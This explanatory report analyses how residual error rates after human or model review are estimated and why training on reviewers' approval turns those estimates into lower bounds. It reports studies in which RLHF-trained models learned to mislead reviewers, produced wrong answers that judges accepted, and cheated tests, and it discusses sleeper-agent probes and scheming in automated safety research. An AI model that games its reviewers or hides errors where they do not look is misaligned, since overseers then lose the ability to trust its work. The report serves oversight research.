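# Why estimates of undetected errors become lower bounds when a model is trained against its reviewers

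## The error rate left after review, and three ways to estimate it

The residual error rate of a review process is the share of approved outputs that are wrong. This rate matters to anyone who uses a language model's work after a person or another program has checked it. Reviewers' records don't distinguish missed errors from correct outputs, so people have to estimate the rate. The three standard methods are planting known errors among the outputs, comparing what several reviewers found, and grading approved outputs a second time. All three tend to give estimates that are too low when developers have trained the model to win its reviewers' approval.

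### Decisions that rest on the number

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing part of the research on whether the next model is safe. People review that research and combine it into an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it does not pursue a hidden objective. Errors that pass review go into the estimate. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here the developer may already have deployed the model by then. The paper offers an argument about a sketched programme, and the error rate left after review in real safety research remains an open question.

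Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 pull requests (proposed code changes) that coding agents had written and open-source projects had accepted. Within 30 days, 4.5% of them had been followed by a change that fixed something they had introduced, or about 4.1% after allowing for mistakes by the model that helped identify the fixes. These figures include only errors that somebody noticed and fixed in that time. It is also uncertain how closely anyone checked the code before accepting it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests have no recorded review, though a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

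In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians checked a model's reading of patients' drug treatment histories and stopped when the residual error fell to 5%. They had to review 44.6% of the patients when the study's own method set the order, and 81.9% when the order was random.

Developers also use approved outputs as training data. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how much wrong outputs reduce the benefit of this training. They had a small language model write solutions to programming problems, ran hidden tests on every solution, and assembled training sets of 1,300 solutions with a chosen share of correct ones. Training on an all-correct set raised the model's success rate on 470 new problems by 7.39 percentage points. The gain was 3.59 points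 when half the solutions were wrong and 1.89 when three quarters were, so it shrank almost in proportion to the training set's residual error rate. Discarding correct solutions barely reduced the gain as long as enough remained to fill the set.

### Terms, and an identity that connects them

An output is one unit of work that a reviewer approves or rejects as a whole, such as an answer, a program or a report. An error is a wrong output, so a report with three mistakes counts as one error. Calling an output wrong requires ground truth, a verdict on correctness that does not depend on the reviewers' judgement. A detector is anything people use to find errors, such as a human reviewer, a test suite, an auditor or a critic model (a model that looks for faults in another model's work).

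The detection probability is the chance that a given detector flags a given error. Recall is the share of all errors that the detector flags, which in expectation is the average of its detection probabilities over the errors present. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well students with Python experience judged model-written programs. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Their judgments were checked against a larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem. Before the model was trained on approval, the students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs in the comparison, so their recall was about 70%.

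A detector's recall varies with the errors it has to detect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the automatic verifiers that developers use in training, cites a verifier that judges answers without a reference solution. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger.

Some errors have zero probability of being detected by any detector in use. They are called undetectable errors relative to those detectors, since a better detector may still find them.

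The residual error rate follows from three other quantities:

residual error rate = error rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share of outputs flagged)

The error rate is the share of all outputs that were wrong before review. Multiplying it by one minus recall gives the share of all outputs that were wrong but passed review. The denominator is the share of outputs the reviewer approved, because the residual rate covers only approved outputs.

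Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove the identity for any finite set of outputs that contains at least one error and at least one output the detector did not flag. Suppose W of N outputs are wrong and the detector flags M outputs, C of them wrong. Then W − C errors remain among the N − M unflagged outputs. Since C is recall times W, and W is the error rate times N, dividing both counts by N gives the formula. In their setting, a score selects the answers that look most doubtful for review and the rest go out unread, so "flagged" means selected for review and the residual rate is the error rate among the unread answers. The same count works when a reviewer reads everything and "flagged" means rejected. From here on, this report uses "flagged" in that second sense.

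### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the counts are expected values, so a real batch would vary around them. A model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of the 120 easy errors and a 50% chance of catching each of the 60 hard ones. The other 20 errors are undetectable. Reviewers raise no false alarms, and whether one catches a particular error does not affect whether another does.

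| Kind of error | Errors before review | Detection probability | Caught by one reviewer | Left among approved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 90% | 108 | 12 |
| Hard | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Undetectable | 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 69% on average | 138 | 62 |

One reviewer catches 138 errors and approves the other 862 outputs, 62 of which are wrong. The residual error rate is 62/862, or 7.2%. The identity gives the same result. The error rate is 0.2, recall is 138/200 = 0.69 and the share flagged is 0.138, so the residual rate is 0.2 × (1 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.138) = 0.072.

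Undetectable errors were a tenth of all errors before review and are nearly a third of those that remain. More reviewers of the same kind would catch more of the easy and hard errors, but even an unlimited number would miss the 20 undetectable ones, which would then make up 2.4% of the 820 outputs still approved.

Small changes to the set-up move the answer in ways that are easy to overlook:

- If the same reviewer gets a batch with only 50 errors, in the same proportions, recall is still 69% but the residual rate drops to 1.6%. A low residual rate may therefore reflect good work by the model rather than good review.
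- If the reviewer also rejects 40 correct outputs, the 62 errors sit among 822 approved ones and the rate rises to 7.5%.
- If somebody repairs the 138 flagged outputs and puts them back, there are 62 errors in 1,000 outputs, or 6.2%. Anyone who quotes a residual rate has to say which pile it refers to.

Outside an invented example, nobody has the table. The reviewer's records show only that 1,000 outputs were read and 138 were flagged. If recall were 90%, those 138 catches would imply about 153 errors in all and a residual rate of 1.8%. If recall were 50%, they would imply 276 errors and a residual rate of 16%. Because the records are the same in both cases, estimating the missed errors requires information from outside one reviewer's verdicts. The three methods differ in where they get it.

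### Three ways to estimate it

Seeding measures reviewers' recall by planting errors among the outputs, without telling the reviewers where they are, and counting how many they catch. Software engineers took up the idea in the 1970s to judge how many bugs a round of testing had left behind. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. It caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, doing better on formulas (66.7%) than on cross-references (53.8%). The method assumes that planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones. A tester who had planted only formula mistakes would have overestimated the checker's recall on papers full of bad cross-references.

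Capture–recapture uses the reviewers' findings alone to estimate how many errors none of them caught. It comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. When two reviewers read the same outputs separately, each reviewer's findings serve as one catch. The less their findings overlap, the more errors both have probably missed. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. The worked example assumes independence, but its errors are not equally easy to find.

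Re-grading estimates the residual rate directly, without estimating recall. A sample of approved outputs is judged again, usually with more time or expertise, and the share found wrong is the estimate. This assumes that the second judgement is right, or at least that it catches whatever the first one missed. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) used re-grading on a small scale to study model judges that look for factual errors in answers based on retrieved passages. People rechecked some of the answers in which a judge had found no fault, which gave an upper limit of about 10% on missed errors. The limit comes from the rule of three, by which finding no errors in n cases puts the true rate below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 10% corresponds to about 30 answers. It accounts for the chance variation in a small sample, but not for errors that the people rechecking the answers also missed.

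### Training on approval, and lower bounds

Many developers train their models on the same kind of judgement that review relies on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, because asking people at every training step would be too expensive. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, how people rate it, and what rating the reward model predicts. Training raises the predicted rating, and it improves correctness only where the two coincide. A reward model that has learned from people who overlook a certain kind of error will tend to reward outputs that contain it. The worked example describes a model before such training. Bowkis and colleagues argue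 that the training concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

This is why the estimates become lower bounds. A lower bound is a number that the true value cannot be smaller than if its assumptions hold. Suppose a method accounts perfectly for every error a reviewer had some chance of catching, but has no access to the rest. In the worked example, it would estimate 42 remaining errors, the 12 easy and the 30 hard, for a residual rate of 4.9%, while the true rate is 7.2%.

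More data of the same kind would not correct the 4.9% estimate. Using a hundred batches instead of one would cut the random scatter to about a tenth, but the estimate would still settle on 4.9%. This differs from imprecision, which can make an estimate too high or too low and shrinks with more data. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. The method in this example does not identify the residual error rate, however many outputs the reviewers read.

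A count of errors found is sure to be a lower bound only if the errors in it are real. The checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%. Its recall on planted mistakes was 60%. If its recall on real mistakes is the same, all its flags, including the false ones, would come to only about 72% of the true number of mistakes, which supports the paper's statement that the checker may give a conservative estimate. A checker with the same recall but a precision below 60% would overcount.

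An estimate that is too low matters most near a threshold. If the limit is 5%, someone relying on the 4.9% estimate would accept the batch even though 7.2% of the approved outputs were wrong, and would keep accepting similar batches with growing confidence as more data came in.

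## First step: find out how far the outputs were trained on reviewers' approval

In the worked example, before any training on approval, 20 of the 62 errors that got past the reviewer were undetectable. Training on the reviewer's verdicts changes that share by an amount that depends on what replaces the errors the reviewer caught, which the review records don't show. Anyone estimating a residual error rate should therefore start with the model's training history.

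### What a round of training removes

Suppose training goes in rounds. In each round the model produces a batch of outputs, a reviewer flags the errors he or she catches, and the developer trains the model until it gives correct outputs in those places. An error type with detection probability p then loses a share p of its members and keeps the rest:

errors left after k rounds = errors at the start × (1 − p)^k

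The easy errors in the example have p = 0.9, so a tenth of them survive each round, compared with half of the hard errors. Undetectable errors have p = 0, so all of them survive any number of rounds.

Real training shifts the model towards outputs that earned more reward rather than deleting errors one by one, but the direction of the shift is the one the formula gives. Suppose an approved output earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. An error that the reviewer catches with probability p then earns 1 − p on average, while a correct output earns 1, because the reviewer in the example raises no false alarms. The difference is p, so training pushes hardest against the errors that reviewers catch most often and not at all against those they never catch.

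The reviewer's recall falls as a result, even if the reviewer is as good as before. Write m for recall, the average of p over the errors. After one round each error counts with weight 1 − p, and working out the new average gives:

fall in recall over one round = variance of p / (1 − m)

Across the 200 errors in the example, the variance of p is 0.085 and m is 0.69, so recall falls by 27 percentage points, to 42%. If all errors were equally easy to find, the variance would be zero and recall would not change. The more the errors differ in difficulty, the faster a recall figure from before training becomes outdated.

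### Filtering and substitution

The formula assumes filtering, in which correct outputs replace the caught errors. Training may also cause substitution, in which errors that the reviewer misses replace some of the caught errors. Only substitution adds to the number of undetectable errors. The table compares the two after one round, using the same invented set-up and expected counts as before. In the substitution column, 28 of the 138 caught errors have become undetectable and the other 110 have become correct outputs.

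| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After filtering | After substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Hard errors | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Undetectable errors | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| All errors before review | 200 | 62 | 90 |
| Caught by one reviewer | 138 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Left among approved outputs | 62 | 36.2 | 64.2 |
| Undetectable share of those left | 32% | 55% | 75% |
| Reviewer's recall | 69% | 42% | 29% |
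| Residual error rate | 7.2% | 3.7% | 6.6% |

Filtering nearly halves the residual error rate, which benefits anyone who uses the outputs, but it makes the estimate of that rate worse. An estimate that covers only the catchable errors would include 16.2 of the 36.2 errors left, compared with 42 of 62 before training, and would put the residual rate at 1.7% when it is actually 3.7%. A second round of filtering would leave 27.6 errors among the approved outputs, 72% of them undetectable. With endless rounds, the reviewer would reject nothing and 2% of the outputs would still be wrong.

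Under substitution the model also makes fewer errors, 90 instead of 200, but slightly more of them get through review than before, 64.2 against 62. The residual error rate still falls from 7.2% to 6.6%, but only because the reviewer now approves 974 outputs instead of 862. More than the original 62 errors get through once about 26 of the 138 caught errors, roughly a fifth, become undetectable.

The reviewer's records are the same in both cases, with 25.8 rejections expected in 1,000 outputs. Someone who still assumed the old recall of 69% would infer from them about 37 errors in all and a residual rate of 1.2%. That is a third of the true rate after filtering and less than a fifth of the true rate after substitution.

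Even simple training can cause substitution. Suppose the developer throws away the 138 rejected outputs and trains the model to imitate the 862 approved ones. If the new model reproduces the mix in the approved outputs, 1,000 fresh outputs contain about 72 errors, of which 23 are undetectable, up from 20 in the original 1,000. In effect, a few caught errors have been replaced by undetectable ones.

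Substitution can be stronger when wrong outputs earn reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that earn reward when a second model judges from the final screen that the task is complete. False approvals reinforce failed attempts, while false rejections mainly slow learning by making rewards rarer. False approvals also seem to be more common. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats that the paper reviewed.

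### The argument that errors gather where reviewers don't look

Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without numbers. They consider tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a safety experiment on one model reveals about another. On such tasks, a person's approval is poor evidence of correctness. Training on approval makes the work look correct to people, so any remaining errors will resemble the ones people miss. Human researchers also write for their peers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research is optimised for approval to a greater extent.

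So far the argument relies only on filtering, which cut the number of errors that got through from 62 to 36 in the worked example. A larger share of the errors can be hard to find even when there are fewer errors overall. Bowkis and colleagues go further and suggest that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research. This would require substitution or one of the other causes they list, such as mistakes that people rarely make and so don't look for. In their example, an agent names a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

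This is an argument, not a measurement. The paper cites figures showing that recent models misbehave under pressure. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of runs on coding tasks that had no solution. These figures don't show that the misbehaviour is concentrated in reviewers' blind spots, and the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The argument also doesn't cover tasks with clear criteria. If a machine can check a proof completely, every error has a detection probability close to 1, so there are few hard-to-detect errors for training to select.

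### The early experiment with human reviewers

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on people. They taught two small models to imitate good answers, then trained them further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after the PPO training without knowing which were which. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The study covered three set-ups because the question task used two different rewards.

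| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | Deepseek-Coder-7B |
| Reward in training | Model of people's verdicts on answers and arguments | Model of user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | 1 if the program passes the two simplest tests |
| Reviewers | 35 experienced English readers from Upwork, a freelancing site, for both question set-ups | Same group | 10 students experienced in Python |
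| Time per output | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three, while correctness barely changed. The last row gives the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues computed only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Questions that only one version answered correctly therefore don't affect the comparison.

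The rate in the last row also helps to separate filtering from substitution. In the worked example, filtering leaves 62 outputs that are wrong both before and after training, with the same errors, so the reviewer misses 58% of them in either version. Under substitution, 90 outputs are wrong in both versions. If the 28 new undetectable errors replace caught easy and hard errors in proportion to their numbers, the reviewer misses 46% of the 90 in the old version and 71% in the new one. Filtering alone should therefore leave the rate roughly unchanged, but it rose by 18 to 24 points. This reasoning assumes that a model repeats its error on a question unless training corrects it. If the model makes a new error each time, filtering can raise the rate as well.

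Other details of the experiment also support substitution. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests, were harder to read, and had fewer of the edge-case mistakes that reviewers looked for first. In the question task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not slackened. When the researchers trained on ground truth instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled reviewers far less often.

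### What the criticism leaves standing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question set-ups were unusual in ways the original paper had not mentioned. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and the reward model was not given the passages at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound right but not to be right. The critics report that its accuracy in the general-reward set-up went from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance for a choice between two options.

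Chandna and colleagues then reran that set-up with the whole passage available to both models, a newer base model (Llama 3.1) with room for the longer text, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and correctness seen in the original did not appear. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the gap still did not appear. So the original result was fragile, and the missing text was only part of the reason. They did not repeat the human study or the task-specific set-up.

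In a reply published with the critique, the original team said they had withheld the passage to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long source, and that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but doubt that the experiment measures how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

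The criticism weakens the programming figures less. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and it limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if those faults explained most of the effect in programming. For someone judging an error estimate, the question figures show what happens when reward cannot depend on correctness. The programming figures are better evidence for the more common case, where reward depends partly on correctness, though they come from ten students and one small model.

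### Later measurements, mostly with models as judges

No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with human reviewers and current models. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 that measured graders against ground truth before and after training used models as the graders.

The most detailed is Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. Zhou then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to give the other one. The preferred answers were the ones the judge had accepted. Zhou checked every answer against the known solution, which the model never saw, either when answering or when judging. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. At least 78%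 of the accepted answers were therefore wrong after training, compared with at least 71% before. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

This looks like substitution. After training, three judges from different model families all accepted wrong answers to 255 questions where they had not all accepted the earlier answer. On 117 of those questions, none of the three had accepted it. When Zhou used the same method and data but trained on exact matches with the solution instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts.

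Zhou's decomposition explains why the effect was so large. The distance between pass rate and accuracy is

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

and it can never exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou had held accuracy down on purpose by making the model answer without showing its reasoning. When the model could reason first, its accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On a test of factual truthfulness, where the model began at 89%, no gap opened. A model that already gets most answers right has little room for errors of any kind, including undetectable ones.

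*CARF* (2026) comes closer to filtering, and it uses human feedback. It compares a model that decides which scientific studies are eligible as evidence with another that has the same base and training data but no feedback from experts. The model with feedback excluded 68% of the clearly ineligible studies that the other model had let in, and 50% of the ambiguous ones. Since 21.5% of the other model's errors were ambiguous, these rates predict an ambiguous share of about 30% among the remaining errors. The measured share was 30.3%. The difference in removal rates thus accounts for nearly all of the shift, though the uncertainty ranges for the two shares overlap, and experts would not necessarily miss an error they find ambiguous.

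A model that checks its own work may become worse at detecting errors during training. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO training and about 45% after it, while its accuracy rose. Filtering could explain the fall if the errors that disappeared were the ones the model could recognise. A general rise in confidence, one of the explanations the paper offers, could also explain it. Either way, a developer who uses the same model to write and to check catches a smaller share of its errors after training.

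Ratings alone can't settle the matter. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while four forms of misleading language became more common. Misleading language isn't the same as error, so the result supports the concern but doesn't show how large the problem is.

### Why training may do less harm, or some good

The main objection is that training can make a model more competent, and competence reduces errors that nobody penalised. A programmer who stops misreading specifications makes fewer mistakes, both visible and invisible, because both kinds had the same cause. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the model became more accurate once it had the information it needed, even though its reward model had learned only from general user preferences.

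In the worked example, one round of filtering reduces the catchable errors left after review from 42 to 16.2, a fall of 61%. For undetectable errors to keep their old share of 32%, training would have to raise the model's competence enough to eliminate 61% of them too, from 20 down to about 8, although it never penalises them. A spillover of that size seems unlikely if the undetectable errors have different causes from the catchable ones, and quite possible if they share a cause. A smaller spillover would still matter to users of the outputs. If a quarter of the undetectable errors disappeared, 31 errors would get through review instead of 36, and the residual error rate would be 3.2%.

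Reviewers may also improve. If experience raised their chance of catching a hard error from 50% to 80%, they would catch nine more errors after filtering, and 27 would get through, of which 74% would be undetectable instead of 55%. Getting better at finding familiar kinds of error therefore lowers the residual rate but makes the estimate a weaker guide to it. Reviewers reduce the undetectable errors only by learning to recognise a new kind of error, and if the developer trains on their new verdicts, training again selects for the errors they still can't recognise.

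Light training may also change very little. If one round corrects only a tenth of the caught errors, 59 errors get through instead of 62, 34% of them are undetectable instead of 32%, and the old recall figure is still about right. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, a model wrongly agreed with its user in 47.4% of cases before training on a flawed reward and 47.9% after, a difference within the margin of error. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared versions of six public models with and without preference training and found no rise in faked answers, which seem to comply with a harmful request but are wrong. With so few models, though, the comparison could only have revealed a large difference.

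The same training recipe can produce different results. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model of 12 billion parameters, changing only the random starting point. In three runs the judge accepted many more wrong answers after training, and in two it did not. Inferring the effect from a description of the training alone is therefore unsafe.

### Evidence that would tell the cases apart

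A developer can measure how far the outputs were trained on reviewers' approval by running the old and new versions of the model on the same tasks, which have known answers and were kept out of training. The same reviewers would judge both versions' outputs in mixed order, without being told which version wrote what. Several reviewers should judge every wrong output, to distinguish errors that all of them miss from errors that only one person overlooks. A falling rejection rate is not enough, because filtering, substitution and growing competence all lower it.

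If training filtered out the errors that reviewers catch, accuracy rises and the number of wrong outputs that every reviewer misses stays about the same. If it replaced them with errors that reviewers miss, that number rises, even if accuracy also improves. If the model became more competent in general, the number falls. Light training changes little. Comparing the kinds of error also helps, since Wen and colleagues learned as much from how their wrong programs had changed as from the rates.

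Running the same test on a copy of the model trained on ground truth instead of approval would show how much of any change is due to training on approval, as it did for Zhou. Usually only developers can do this. Outsiders may have to settle for comparing successive released versions, which differ in many other ways.

Such a test covers only tasks with known answers, and the worst cases may be tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues propose, among other measurements, having non-experts review work on tasks that only an expert can judge reliably. This would put a figure on their argument, with the expert supplying the ground truth.

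### What to ask about a model's training

An estimator rarely has before-and-after results. These questions are a substitute, and a developer should be able to answer most of them.

- Whose judgements entered training? Paid raters, users, other models and automatic tests all count, and so does any step in which the developer kept approved outputs and threw the rest away. Ask about selection at the time of use as well. When Zhou had a small model write 16 programs per problem and let it choose the one it judged best, its pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 points, against 20 points for a single program. No training had taken place, and the chosen programs passed the real tests about as often as a random one (29% against 27%).
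- Through what reward model did the judgements act, and could it tell right from wrong? A reward model that never sees the source document can only reward how an answer sounds. An automatic reward may also copy reviewers' habits without using their verdicts. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, passing the two simplest tests correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two reviewers agreed with each other (0.63) and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).
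- For how long did the training run, and did accuracy on independent tests rise along with the reward? Duration on its own is a poor guide. Over five rounds of Zhou's training the pass rate climbed to about 90% and then stayed there, so a short run can be enough when the judge is easy to satisfy. A reward that keeps rising while independently measured accuracy stands still is a warning of substitution.
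- Do the people or models making the estimate share those judges' blind spots? They may be the same people, or different people with the same instructions, the same few minutes and the same tools. A model judge may come from the same family as the one used in training. The more they have in common, the more of the errors that training left alone will be invisible to the estimators too. An estimator who can get no answer to this question should assume that the overlap is large.

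## Planting known errors to measure what reviewers catch

A model's training history shows whether an error estimate is likely to be too high or too low. Making the estimate requires knowing the reviewers' recall, the share of errors they catch, and planting known errors is the most direct way to measure it.

### The procedure and its origin

1. Write the seeds. Take outputs already known to be correct, put one error into each, and record what and where it is. If a seeded output also contained a natural error, a reviewer might reject it for that reason and get credit for the seed.
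2. Mix the seeded outputs with ordinary ones, without telling the reviewers which they are or how many there are.
3. After the review, divide the number of seeds caught by the number planted. This is the measured recall.
4. Check that the natural errors the reviewers flagged are real, and divide their number by the measured recall.

In one line:

estimated errors = natural errors found × seeds planted / seeds caught

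Subtracting the errors found from the estimated total gives an estimate of the errors still in the batch. Someone also has to remove the planted errors, especially the ones the reviewers missed.

Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, credit the idea to Harlan Mills, who proposed it in a 1972 IBM report on the statistical validation of computer programs. In his version, testers corrected both planted and real faults as they found them. Lloyd and colleagues explain that the number of faults found depends on how many there are and on how easily testing finds them. The count alone can't separate the two, but the planted faults provide separate information about how easily testing finds faults.

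Planting errors helps most when testing has found few faults. Lloyd and colleagues simulated a program with 400 faults and gave each about an 18% chance of being found. Estimates based only on the timing of the discoveries failed to give a finite number in 54% of runs. With 40 planted faults, or seeds, the failure rate fell to 32%, and with 200 seeds there were no failures. Once testing had found about two thirds of the faults, seeds added too little to justify the effort of finding them. All of this assumes that every fault, planted or real, is equally likely to be found. Where that looks doubtful, Lloyd and colleagues suggest sorting the faults into groups of more similar ones.

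### The estimate in the worked example

Suppose the seed writers know about the easy and hard errors in the worked example and plant two easy ones for every hard one, which matches the natural ratio. The numbers are still invented expected counts. The reviewer catches 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.3 of every three seeds, so measured recall is 76.7%. The reviewer also catches 138 natural errors, so the estimated total of natural errors is 138 / 0.767 = 180.

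That is exactly the number of easy and hard errors in the batch, but the real total is 200. The calculation leaves out the 20 undetectable errors because the reviewer finds none of them and nobody planted any like them. The estimated residual rate is therefore the 4.9% lower bound reached earlier, not the true 7.2%.

Planting more seeds makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to 200. With 30 seeds, measured recall is typically within 7 points of 76.7%, which puts the estimate between about 165 and 198. With 300 seeds, the range narrows to 175–185.

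After a round of training with substitution, the reviewer catches 25.8 errors per 1,000 outputs. Dividing by the seed recall of 0.767 gives an estimate of 34 errors, but there are 90. Part of the shortfall comes from the mix of seeds. Training removed most of the easy errors, so the catchable ones are now 12 easy and 30 hard, while the seeds are still mostly easy. Using two easy seeds for every five hard ones, to match the new ratio, would lower the recall to 61.4% and raise the estimate to 42. The other 48 errors are undetectable, and no mix of easy and hard seeds would reveal them.

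The seed test doesn't reveal any change after training. The reviewer still catches 76.7% of the old kind of seed because both the reviewer and the seeds are the same. A team that repeats the test every quarter and finds steady recall learns that its reviewers still catch these seeds at the same rate, but learns little about the model.

### Recall measured once and reused

Seeding takes work, so a team may measure recall once and keep using the figure. The human study by Wen and colleagues suggests how far off the resulting estimate can be. With the general reward, the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, so recall fell from 53.3% to 29.8%. For every 100 errors, reviewers then caught about 30, and a team still using the old recall would estimate a total of 29.8 / 0.533, or about 56. It would estimate that reviewers had missed about 26 errors, when they had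 missed 70.

In the programming experiment, which the critique of the study weakens less, recall fell from 70.4% to 52.1%, so reviewers caught about 52 of every 100 errors and missed 48. An estimate based on the old recall would put the total at 74, which accounts for only 22 of the 48 missed errors. Even in this milder result, more than half of the undetected errors would go uncounted.

### How planted errors differ from natural ones

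OpenAI ran into this problem while training CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) used two collections of faulty code. For the first, contractors inserted bugs into answers written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The second contained answers from OpenAI's ordinary labelling work that a rater had scored low, pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average.

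The comparison is lopsided, so it doesn't establish that seeds of this kind make reviewers look worse than they are. Every bug in the second collection had already been caught by a person. The collection left out bugs that raters had overlooked, and there were some, since CriticGPT later found problems in answers that raters had called flawless. The contractors had also made their bugs hard on purpose, with access to a critic model and instructions to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The study therefore shows that these seeds were harder than the errors reviewers catch, but not whether they were as hard as the errors reviewers miss, which is the more important question here.

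McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of inserted bugs is quite different from that of natural model errors. Their critic had trained mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. Measuring its recall with more inserted bugs of the same kind would have overestimated the share of natural errors it caught, because the test would have shared the gaps in the training data.

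Wen and colleagues found a larger difference with another kind of detector, a probe, which is a small classifier that looks at a model's internal activations instead of its output. An earlier team had used one to detect flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen flawed output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The probe scored 99.3% on the deliberately trained flaws. On errors from models trained with ordinary RLHF, it did little better than chance, even after Wen and colleagues had added a small neural network, searched over many settings and kept the best result.

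An estimator who used the sleeper agent's programs as seeds would have concluded that almost nothing gets past the probe. That result doesn't carry over to human reviewers, who work differently. The probe may have picked up some trace of a model acting on its trigger, and a model that has merely become good at writing plausible wrong programs may leave no such trace. Any seeding test can go wrong in the same way, because a detector may respond to something that planting introduces and natural errors lack. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training classifiers to tell edited code from untouched code. Small models struggled, so the edits left no trivial giveaway, though larger models did better.

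### Tests of AI reviewers in 2026

Several researchers have recently measured AI reviewers by planting errors in documents. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. Each planted error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, so a careful reader could find it. The models caught 12.1% of the errors. When the prompt also told them to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the claims about figures against the figures, they caught 22.2%. Recall therefore depended on the prompt, and applying the higher recall to reviews written under the ordinary prompt would underestimate the total number of errors by nearly half.

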